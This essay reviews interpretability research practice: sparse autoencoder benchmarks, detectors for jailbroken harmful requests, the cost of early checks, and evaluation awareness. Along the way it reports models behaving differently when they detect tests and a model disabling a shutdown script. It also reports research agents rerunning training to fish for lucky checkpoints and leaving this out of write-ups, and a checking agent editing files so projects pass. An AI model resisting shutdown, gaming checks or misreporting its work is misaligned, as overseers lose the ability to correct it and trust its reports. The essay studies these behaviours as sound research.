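An autoencoder might be useful even if its ratings are unreliable. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test of this. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including those disguised by "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

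Their baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags a prompt if the sum is high enough. They expected a detector built from a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to fit coincidences in the training data.

The opposite happened. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

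The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These probes lost only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the autoencoder adapted to chat. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the information the detector needed.

Smith and colleagues changed direction partly because of this experiment, but they also cite other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and on steering their behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes in difficult conditions. Autoencoders at first looked promising for finding coincidences and bad labels in a dataset, but simple methods achieved similar results. An earlier post from the same project had been more favourable, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the later results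 as "substantially more negative".

One reader of the Google DeepMind report criticised the choice of task, pointing out that a linear probe is almost the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. An autoencoder might instead find the model's own concept, which could differ slightly from what people mean by "harmful". The reader thought it would be more damning if autoencoders failed to predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse. Smith and colleagues themselves became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a probe on unfamiliar data. These are good reasons not to generalise the result to every use of autoencoders, but detecting harmful requests is an important task, and the probe did it better with less compute.

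### Autoencoders that are partly random

Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model, but in February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each entry is active, and a decoder, which gives each entry a direction in the model's activations. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random, and another fixed the encoder's. A third, which they call soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept it close to its random starting point.

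If the standard scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned a model's features, full training should win easily. The main results were:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability rating | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing for concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact in a model without affecting others. For instance, after a successful edit, the model outputs that Paris is in Japan but still outputs that Parisians speak French.

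The table makes the random baselines look better than they are, since the figures for rebuilding and editing come from the soft-frozen version. "Close" there means a cosine of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point, where 1 means that they are identical and 0 that they are at right angles. Suppose r is the random starting direction and t is a meaningful direction at right angles to it. The direction

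0.8 r + 0.6 t

satisfies the limit, and its cosine with t is 0.6. The model has 2,304 dimensions at the layer they studied, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal, especially as its encoder is free to change.

The fully fixed versions did worse on some measures, scoring about 0.6 on rebuilding and between 0.57 and 0.63 on editing. But in one comparison on probing, a random decoder matched full training, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a concept by chance. About 30% of the entries in one autoencoder with a random encoder had interpretability ratings above 0.7.

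The experiment shows that the probing score in particular is a poor measure of what an autoencoder has learned. Korznikov and colleagues present the experiment as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, and it doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones. In their artificial data, one autoencoder design did much better than the rest, recovering 43% of the known features when some were much rarer than others and 99.9% when all were equally common.

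### Noise in the scores

Some of the gaps in the table may be too small to mean anything. In May 2026 Chanin scored one autoencoder five times on each of the standard tests, changing only the random seed. On the probing test, two single scores had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise. The threshold for automatic ratings was lower, at 0.016, which suggests that full training does improve those slightly. (This comparison is rough, because the two studies set up their ratings differently and the thresholds ignore the variation between training runs.)

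When Chanin compared four similar designs, only 7 of 34 measures could separate them with any confidence, and four of those seven measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations. The most reliable of the other three was a version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of 5.

Automatic ratings also depend on how they are run. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices about the rating procedure changed the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. Fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right words in a text have been marked, was unreliable in every condition. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but their result does not depend on it alone. They found similar overlap between trained and random networks with detection, the most stable of the four methods that van der Ben and colleagues tested.

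An average rating can also hide the features that matter. Smith and colleagues describe a deliberately bad autoencoder in which most entries each respond to one pair of words, and only a few uninterpretable entries reconstruct the activations. If 9,000 of 10,000 entries are the kind that are easy to interpret, the average rating will be excellent. They recommend also weighting each entry by how often it is active.

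Good scores don't guarantee that two autoencoders contain the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million sets of activations with others trained on 500 million. The smaller runs often came close to the full run on rebuilding activations and several other measures. Yet for one design, only 2% of features closely matched those of the full run when training used 5 million sets, and 29% when it used 50 million. A smaller run may be enough for someone who only wants to rebuild activations, but a researcher who makes a claim about a particular feature should check that it appears again in another run.

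### What the delay cost and what survived

By 2026 researchers had published well over a hundred studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing alone. Not all of this work was wasted. The losses were probably greatest in comparisons where a new design won by a small margin on a noisy or misleading score, and in later designs that built on the winner. Smith and colleagues, whose own team had been one of the largest investors in autoencoders, speculated that the field had over-invested in them and recommended less effort on improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active entries.

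The detailed claims made in 2023 have held up well. Bricken and colleagues tested the Arabic feature by intervening on the model and by looking for it in a second one, and nothing in later work suggests they were wrong about it. The hope that an autoencoder would produce a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts has held up much less well.

Autoencoders have also helped researchers notice things they weren't looking for. While preparing their detector of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues saw that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such differences before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder contributed to the near-perfect score of the linear probe that outperformed it. They thought they might never have noticed the problem with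 linear probes alone, but Kantamneni and colleagues, working at about the same time, found similar problems by reading the texts that most strongly activated a probe.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, defends a more limited role for autoencoders in a reply to the Google DeepMind report. Another commenter had compared them to clustering methods, which give a useful first impression of data but often divide it in odd places. Marks mostly agreed, but thinks even a vague understanding of a model can be useful, and that interpretability could help most where researchers can't collect the examples needed to train a probe. Marks and colleagues had worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They reduced this bias without any data labelled by gender, by inspecting the classifier's features and removing those related to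 gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but still thinks the approach could solve harder cases.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that combine to give operations in the same set. For example, the ways of shuffling five cards form a group, because one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as a single shuffle. There are 120 such shuffles and 14,400 ordered pairs of them. Researchers can train a small network to output the result of combining any pair, and then try to work out how it does so.

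Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the network represents each operation as a matrix. To combine a and b, it in effect multiplies their matrices and looks for the operation c that makes

trace(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

as large as possible, where ρ(a) is the matrix for a and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The largest value occurs when c is the correct answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the network sorts operations into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put the same card on top, and uses several such sortings to narrow down the answer.

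According to Lan and colleagues, both explanations had passed peer review and looked credible, but they contradicted each other. The two studies had used different methods, so their results were not directly comparable. In 2025 Wu and colleagues put both explanations into a single framework and showed that each was partly right.

Lan and colleagues see this as a warning, because anyone who had to rely on one of the explanations in 2024 could not have known which to trust. The case is also fairly encouraging, because the correction came about two years after the first publication, half the time it took for Guided Backpropagation. It probably also took little work and caused little disruption, although nobody seems to have recorded either. The networks are small enough to retrain quickly and to test on every possible input, and no company depends on them.

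An earlier random-network control would probably not have settled this dispute, because both accounts described something the trained network really did. The most useful test was an experiment that would turn out differently under each account, and nobody could design it until Stander and colleagues had proposed the second account. In this case, the defenders of speed are right that a new hypothesis can do more than a stricter test of the old one.

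### Which checks could have come sooner

The delays look different once we ask what each check required:

| Check | Possible from | Done | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided saliency maps with random weights | 2014 | 2018 | Only the method itself |
| Automatic ratings with random networks | 2023 | 2023 on one layer, 2025 on larger models | An autoencoder and a language model to rate it |
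| Autoencoders against linear probes on harmful requests | August 2024 | March 2025 | Good public autoencoders for a chat model |
| Partly random autoencoders on the standard tests | December 2024 | February 2026 | The *SAEBench* tests |
| Repeated scoring with new random seeds | December 2024 | May 2026 | The *SAEBench* tests |
| Rival explanations of group multiplication | 2024 | 2025 | The rival explanation |

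Neither scoring the same autoencoder five times nor testing partly random ones required a new idea. The first is about the simplest check there is. For the second, Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about twelve hours on a single graphics processor. If somebody had run both checks when *SAEBench* came out, designers would have known more than a year earlier which scores to distrust. These omissions are the best evidence in the record against sloppiness, because the checks were familiar, took little compute and were likely to affect many later papers.

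The practical tests are a weaker example. Google DeepMind's team published its comparison only about seven months after releasing the autoencoders that made it possible. A negative result in 2023 would have been difficult to interpret, since people could have blamed a small model or a poorly trained autoencoder. Even in 2025, Smith and colleagues felt they had to retrain their autoencoders on chat data to make the comparison fair. The change in Kantamneni and colleagues' results also shows that a quick practical test can mislead, in that case by making the method look better than it was.

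However, strong baselines did exist in 2023. Another researcher who replied to the Google DeepMind report recalled finding that year that a very simple method worked well for both detecting a concept and steering a model. The method takes the difference between the average activations for examples with the concept and for examples without it. The result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the researcher regretted not publishing it more prominently. The researcher had not compared the method with autoencoders because autoencoders were only just becoming known.

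Some of the later checks depended on exploratory work. Chanin compared the benchmark scores with the truth using artificial activations built from known features, a test nobody could have built without the theory of superposition. Bricken and colleagues understood why random networks got high ratings only after looking through the features and seeing how many responded to a single token. An outsider demanding rigour in 2021 could have asked for a random-network control, but could not have said which scores it would discredit or why.

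The easiest missed opportunity required no further experiment. Bricken and colleagues had run the right control, found that the shuffled model did better on one of their scores, and explained why correctly. One more sentence in the main text, beside the automatic ratings, might have kept other researchers from trusting those ratings for the next fifteen months.

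## When an early check is worth its cost

Few precautions are as cheap as one more sentence in a paper, and some checks take more work than they save. A simple rule shows roughly where the line falls. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an established formula. A check is worth running now if

C + (1 − p) × r × V < p × d × D

where C is the cost of the check, p is the chance that the result is wrong, and d is the chance that the check catches the error if there is one. The check also has a chance r of wrongly rejecting a good idea, which would have been worth V. D is the downstream cost, the work that others would spend on the false result before somebody found it out. C, V and D are all in person-days.

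Suppose a check takes 2 days, the chance of error is 0.4, and the check catches 70% of errors. It also wrongly rejects 10% of good ideas, each worth 20 days. The expected loss from checking is 2 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 3.2 days. If an uncaught error would waste D days of later work, the expected saving is 0.4 × 0.7 × D, or 0.28D days. The check is worthwhile when D exceeds 3.2 / 0.28, or about 11 days.

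If the result is a private note, and the one colleague who uses it would lose three days before noticing the problem, the check saves 0.84 days on average and costs 3.2. The researcher should skip it. If the same result is a released method that ten groups take up, and each would lose 15 days, the check saves 42 days for the same 3.2. Nothing about the result or the check has changed, only the number of people relying on it. A note that was fine to leave unchecked in March may therefore need a check in April, when somebody decides to build a tool on it. (The psychology simulations gave a similar answer in other units, since checking paid there once a false result led to more than about two follow-up studies.)

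### Inputs that nobody knows

The answer depends heavily on numbers that researchers can only guess:

| Change to the example | The check pays once the downstream cost exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 days |
| The check takes 2.2 hours | 5 days |
| The chance of error is 0.7 | 5 days |
| The chance of error is 0.1 | 54 days |
| The check catches only 20% of errors | 40 days |
| The check wrongly rejects 30% of good ideas | 20 days |
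| A good idea is worth 200 days | 50 days |

The time a check takes is the easiest factor to measure when judging whether it is worthwhile. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues had three members of their team check 30 pieces of interpretability research by rerunning the code and trying the findings on new models or inputs. The checks took 2.2 hours on average, though checks of human-written work often took more than three.

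The chance of error is much harder to estimate. More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, but many of these failures were missing software packages or files that would not open, and a finding can be true even if its code is broken. AI agents also produced 20 of the projects, so the figure is weak evidence about the field's published papers.

The catch rate, d, depends on the kind of error. For a systematic error, simply repeating the experiment has a d close to zero, so the repeat would rarely be worth doing, even if missing the error would lead to a lot of wasted work later.

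People who favour speed and people who favour checks probably disagree most about V, the value of a good idea. If a good idea is worth 200 days, lost ideas account for 12 of the 14 days on the left side of the rule, and the check itself accounts for only 2. Somebody who thinks that the right concepts are rare and enormously valuable therefore has a coherent reason to dislike checks. But a researcher can lose fewer good ideas by dropping an idea only after it fails two independent checks. Wrongful rejections then fall to 1%, while the checks still catch 49% of errors. Only ideas that fail the first check need a second, so the average time spent checking rises only to about 2.7 days. Checking is then worthwhile if a missed error would waste about 20 days of later work, instead of 50.

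### Deadlines

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for hurrying because interpretability is in a race with the intelligence of AI models. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thinks that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, those systems could arrive years before there is a reliable way to examine them.

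Evidence from late 2026 supports the premise that AI is advancing quickly. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report whose title states its main finding, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI research inside Anthropic now goes about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. Interpretability research may be speeding up too, but people are not getting faster at reading and judging its results.

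Amodei asks for more researchers, more investment by companies, and chip export controls, which might give the field an extra year or two. None of this involves skipping checks. A defender of speed could still argue that a field in a race can't stop to check its work, and a small calculation can test this.

Suppose a team needs 12 months to turn a research direction into a working tool, and 40% of directions are wrong. Without checks, the team learns that a direction was wrong only when the tool fails at the end. A check takes one month, with the same catch rate and rate of wrongful rejection as before, and the team always has another direction to try. Its chances of producing a working tool in time are:

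| Time available | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 0% |
| 18 months | 60% | 82% |
| 24 months | 84% | 82% |
| 36 months | 94% | 97% |

A team with only 12 months has no time for the check. With 18 months, the check helps a great deal, because the team can't recover from a year spent on the wrong direction. With 24 months, a team that skips the check has time for a second full attempt and does slightly better than one that checks. So checking is better when the deadline leaves time for a check but not for starting again.

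There are two good arguments for skipping early checks. First, if nobody has a second direction to try, a check can't improve the chance of success, although it can prevent false confidence. Second, if three teams each follow a different direction without checks, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right, even with a 12-month deadline. But this takes three times as many people, and somebody still has to work out which of the three tools works. If they judge by a misleading score, they may pick a wrong one.

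### Findings that inform a release

Interpretability findings no longer affect only other research. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursued consistently. It based this partly on an assessment that used simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, and found no evidence of such goals.

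Interpretability was only one part of this evidence. The company described its interpretability work on recent models such as Opus 4.5 as "limited", and said that none of its main claims was sufficient alone. It is hard to say how much a false finding would have changed the outcome. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents closely, calls the company's judgements about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold "a function of vibes", but agrees that most of the resulting decisions are good.

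A check is worthwhile even when a finding has only a small influence on a release decision. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a false finding leads to the wrong decision, and that correcting the mistake would take 10,000 person-days. That adds 100 person-days to the expected later work, about nine times the break-even point in the first example. The true figure could be far higher, and some harms can't be undone.

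The most specific use of interpretability has been to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only in tests would make the tests useless. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's testing, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The idea is to find the direction in the activations that represents "this is a test", suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. The risk report cites the use of interpretability tools, along with improved tests and observations from pilot use, as grounds for thinking that evaluation awareness was not hiding important problems.

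An error in this kind of experiment tends to produce a reassuring result. If researchers suppress a direction that has nothing to do with noticing tests, the model will probably behave as before, and they may conclude that its good behaviour does not depend on being tested. To catch this error, they need a model known to behave differently in tests, rather than a random network, so that they can confirm that suppressing the direction changes its behaviour.

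By November 2026 Anthropic was also using interpretability to measure how common evaluation awareness is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested appears connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

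The 43% also depends on the accuracy of the scoring. If the method catches 80% of real cases and never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 54%. If it also flags 40% of the transcripts in which awareness played no part, the true share is only about 8%. The rise between models is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model, provided the method makes the same mistakes on each. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its *Risk Report* of August 2026, which lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

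A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found a problem had there been one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the tools would detect one 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If they would detect one only 30% of the time, it falls only to about 3.5%.

Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting problems. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. But a planted flaw, like a planted circuit, may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. According to Anthropic's risk report, researchers in one such exercise had to use heavy-handed training to give the model a consistent hidden goal, and further training to keep it from readily confessing that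 goal.

### AI agents as explorers

AI agents, language models that can write code and run experiments with little supervision, make exploration take much less effort, but somebody has to check their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

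Their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so chance would make a useless method look effective. If ten runs differ only by random noise, the best will typically score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would need to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which removes some of the benefit of using one.

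Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different weakness. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 in model credits. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

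This is an example of the wrongful rejection described in the rule, and it shows how a bad check can be worse than none. If a hasty test rejects half of all good ideas, the break-even point in the first example rises from 11 days to about 29. The agents then made a second mistake by presenting their weak negative results as substantive findings.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. One agent ran a fairer comparison that overturned its own headline claim, and reported the result. These findings may differ from Epoch AI's because of the models or because of the task, since Epoch AI's agents had a score to beat and could benefit from lucky runs. Both studies are small. In a shorter account, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team also note that their reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and that they themselves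 are known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress.

In interpretability, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten agents could find the best sparse autoencoder feature for a concept, such as Portuguese, among 131,072 candidates. The agents wrote their own test texts and checked which features responded. A good set of texts includes near misses, such as an English text about Portuguese, which should not activate a feature for the language itself.

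The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that respond to the concept and not to other texts, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues tested whether adding the chosen feature's direction to the model's activations moved its output towards the concept more than adding a random direction of the same size did. The best agent scored 31.5 on this test, against 57.8 for the experts' features. Agents also often misread their own measurements. They are already good at finding features that correlate with a concept, but correlation is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead a researcher who stops there.

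### AI agents as checkers

Agents can also do the checking. Bai and colleagues built one that reruns a project's code, compares the results with the report, and tries the findings on new models and data. They tested it on 30 projects, of which ten were agents' replications of published interpretability research, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were human-written. The checking agent usually took less than 30 minutes on agents' work and about an hour on human-written work.

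The agent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human checkers had found, and reported another 51. If all 51 were real, the human checkers caught 63% of the known failures and the agent caught 86%. When the agent could not run the code, its agreement with the human checkers fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

Some of the failures were serious. One agent wrote that its work "strongly supports" a proposed circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another ran the right control, found that removing its circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, and still claimed the circuit was important. In a third project, the reported correlation was 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human checker missed this.

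The checking agent had faults too. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, although it was told not to. It also missed 20 failures that people caught. In one of these, the report presented a neuron's score from a single translation task as covering the full set. Bai and colleagues used only one system, Claude Code, as the checker and suggest trying a mixture of models. That seems wise, since a checker prone to the same systematic errors as the explorer will approve them.

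Kirgis and colleagues' agents also received AI reviews, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognised quality or simply rejected everything, which would catch every error but also throw away every good idea. A good paper would have served as a control.

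Making a check faster lowers the break-even point, but not to zero, because the check still rejects some good ideas. Even if the check in the first example took no time, it would be worth running only if the downstream work took more than about 4 days. Running a checker several times can increase the number of good ideas rejected. Bai and colleagues ran theirs three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. If each run wrongly failed 10% of sound items, and the runs erred independently, 27% of sound items would fail.

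## Proposals for keeping speed while catching errors

Every check rejects some good ideas, so its timing matters. A strict check at the start of a project can end a good idea before anyone has seen what it could do, while a check long after publication may come when other people have already wasted months on a flawed result. Interpretability researchers have proposed several points at which to check work, and each proposal leaves room for some kind of sloppiness.

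### Standards that rise during a project

Neel Nanda, who has supervised more than twenty papers, divides research into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they run many quick experiments to find out which questions are worth asking. Understanding begins when they have a specific hypothesis and some idea of what evidence would count against it. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims and collect enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader.

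During exploration, Nanda judges work by how much the researcher learns per unit of time. If experiments run quickly, that might mean making a new plot every few minutes and changing approach if two hours pass and the researcher has learned nothing. The researcher needs no plan and can spend the time on a single prompt. Believing something false for a while does little harm, because a steady supply of varied evidence should expose the mistake. Nanda thinks beginners often get stuck because they feel they should already have a hypothesis to test.

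In the later stages, the researcher should presume that each result is false and try to disprove it. Hand-picked examples are no longer enough, so the researcher picks examples at random. The researcher also compares the method with strong, simple alternatives and looks for a boring explanation of the same observations. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

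A loose search followed by a strict test can work well. Suppose a researcher looks through 10,000 autoencoder entries for one that is active on five legal texts and inactive on five non-legal texts. If every entry were active at random on half of all texts, about ten would fit by chance, since 10,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 10. Testing those entries on ten new texts would eliminate all of them about 99% of the time. The test would not catch a systematic error, though, such as mistaking an entry that responds to numbered paragraphs for one that responds to legal language.

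The main weakness of this scheme is that later experiments may never test an early belief. Suppose the researcher looks at five prompts on the first afternoon and decides that the interesting computation happens in layer 12. If every later experiment examines only layer 12, none of them can show that the choice was wrong. Nanda suggests keeping a running list of the researcher's beliefs, with the experiments behind each one. That helps if the list includes beliefs with no experiments behind them, but these are the easiest to leave out. Nanda also warns that people who are not sceptical enough don't notice the problem, because to them it just feels like doing research.

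The stages also apply only to the researcher's own work. A colleague can build a tool on an exploratory note, even one whose author called the result a guess, before anyone has carried out the later stages.

### Testing methods on outside tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) recommends judging interpretability research by how much it helps with tasks outside interpretability. Nanda's team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but was disappointed with the field's progress. Autoencoders left out part of what they were meant to reconstruct, and this error showed no sign of going away. When researchers switched off one component of a network, others sometimes compensated, which made the experiment hard to interpret. Newer models had also begun to do things that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as behaving differently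 when they detected a test.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal on the way to making advanced AI safe, such as stopping future models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the goal. A proxy task is good enough only if success would persuade the researcher that they were closer to the goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda explained that researchers can use the task to help check whether a finding is true and the goal to help judge whether it is useful. Proxy tasks could supply some of the scoreboard that Furman finds missing from interpretability.

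The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took one pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and computed the difference between the model's activations on the two. When they subtracted this difference from the activations during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method.

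Several other directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not bring back blackmail, one of the behaviours of interest. A researcher who measured only what the model wrote about tests could not have distinguished these directions from the successful one. Google DeepMind mentions that the successful direction might also have contained something that provoked bad behaviour by itself, but doubts that this is the explanation.

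The team also recommends trying simple methods first. It did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, and found that the model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

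Researchers who follow this approach can leave the mechanism unexplained, and can explore loosely for a limited time. The team aims for two weeks, after which a project needs a proxy task or at least a successful prediction, such as one about how an intervention will change the model's behaviour. This would mainly catch methods that score well on interpretability's own measures but have no further use. Google DeepMind's negative results with autoencoders came from tests of this kind.

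### Two problems with proxy tasks

Researchers can do well on a proxy task without understanding anything. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on real deception. The team proposes continually looking for ways in which success on the proxy could fail to reflect progress toward the goal.

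The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this problem will shape the whole field. Studying a model's internals takes more work than studying its outputs, but proxy tasks don't reward the extra understanding. Projects will therefore survive if they beat simpler methods on some metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The post recommends committing either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

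That choice seems too stark, since a proxy task can test understanding, as the exercises with planted flaws do. But such tasks are hard to design. In one exercise, the teams looking for a model's hidden goal received a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

Google DeepMind also lets researchers choose a proxy task after seeing their results. This is reasonable for exploration, but it allows the cherry-picking that proxy tasks should prevent. If a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to succeed on any one task, a team that tries ten independent tasks has about a 40% chance of at least one apparent success. An fMRI scan of a dead salmon showed apparently active voxels for the same reason. The team could avoid this error by retesting the method on a task it had not used to choose the claim.

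The other problem is that a deadline can make researchers drop a good idea too early. Suppose every good research direction shows promise within eight weeks, but only some do so within two. A researcher with a two-week limit can try four times as many directions as one with an eight-week limit, and so will find more good ones if over a quarter of the good directions show promise that early. The shorter limit is still a mistake if the slow directions are by far the most valuable.

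One of Google DeepMind's own examples supports this objection. A project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This eventually led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the direction would make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have failed if it had begun with a proxy task. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because it has early access to new models and excellent judgement about what to pursue, though most researchers would probably like to think they have such judgement too.

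The team accepts that aggressive time limits may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much. They want part of the field to keep doing curiosity-driven work, but expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it. Researchers can also continue after two weeks if they deliberately decide to.

Researchers' goals for interpretability also affect which proxy tasks they find sensible. Bau thinks helping people learn from AI systems is more important than lie detection, and that the field does too little of it. Judging research by a deception-detection benchmark would undervalue that work.

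### Aiming for complete understanding instead

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. Gao compares learning about a model from its behaviour to debugging a program by printing occasional messages, which reveal little at a time and can be misleading. Complete understanding would be more like using a proper debugger. It should also be more likely to apply to future models, because people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

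Gao values open exploration and thinks it produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but also insists that a healthy field needs feedback. According to Gao, complete understanding has good feedback of its own, from two kinds of test:

- Researchers explain when each feature is active, then replace the network's real activations with those that the explanations predict.
- Researchers propose a circuit for some behaviour, then disrupt the activations that the circuit treats as irrelevant.

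If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before in both tests. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao knows of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for progress. But a stricter test makes a paper's results look less impressive, so Gao wants the field to give much more credit for rigour.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 in total. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. But they had to train new, unusually sparse models, so they have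 not yet shown that ordinary models contain such simple circuits.

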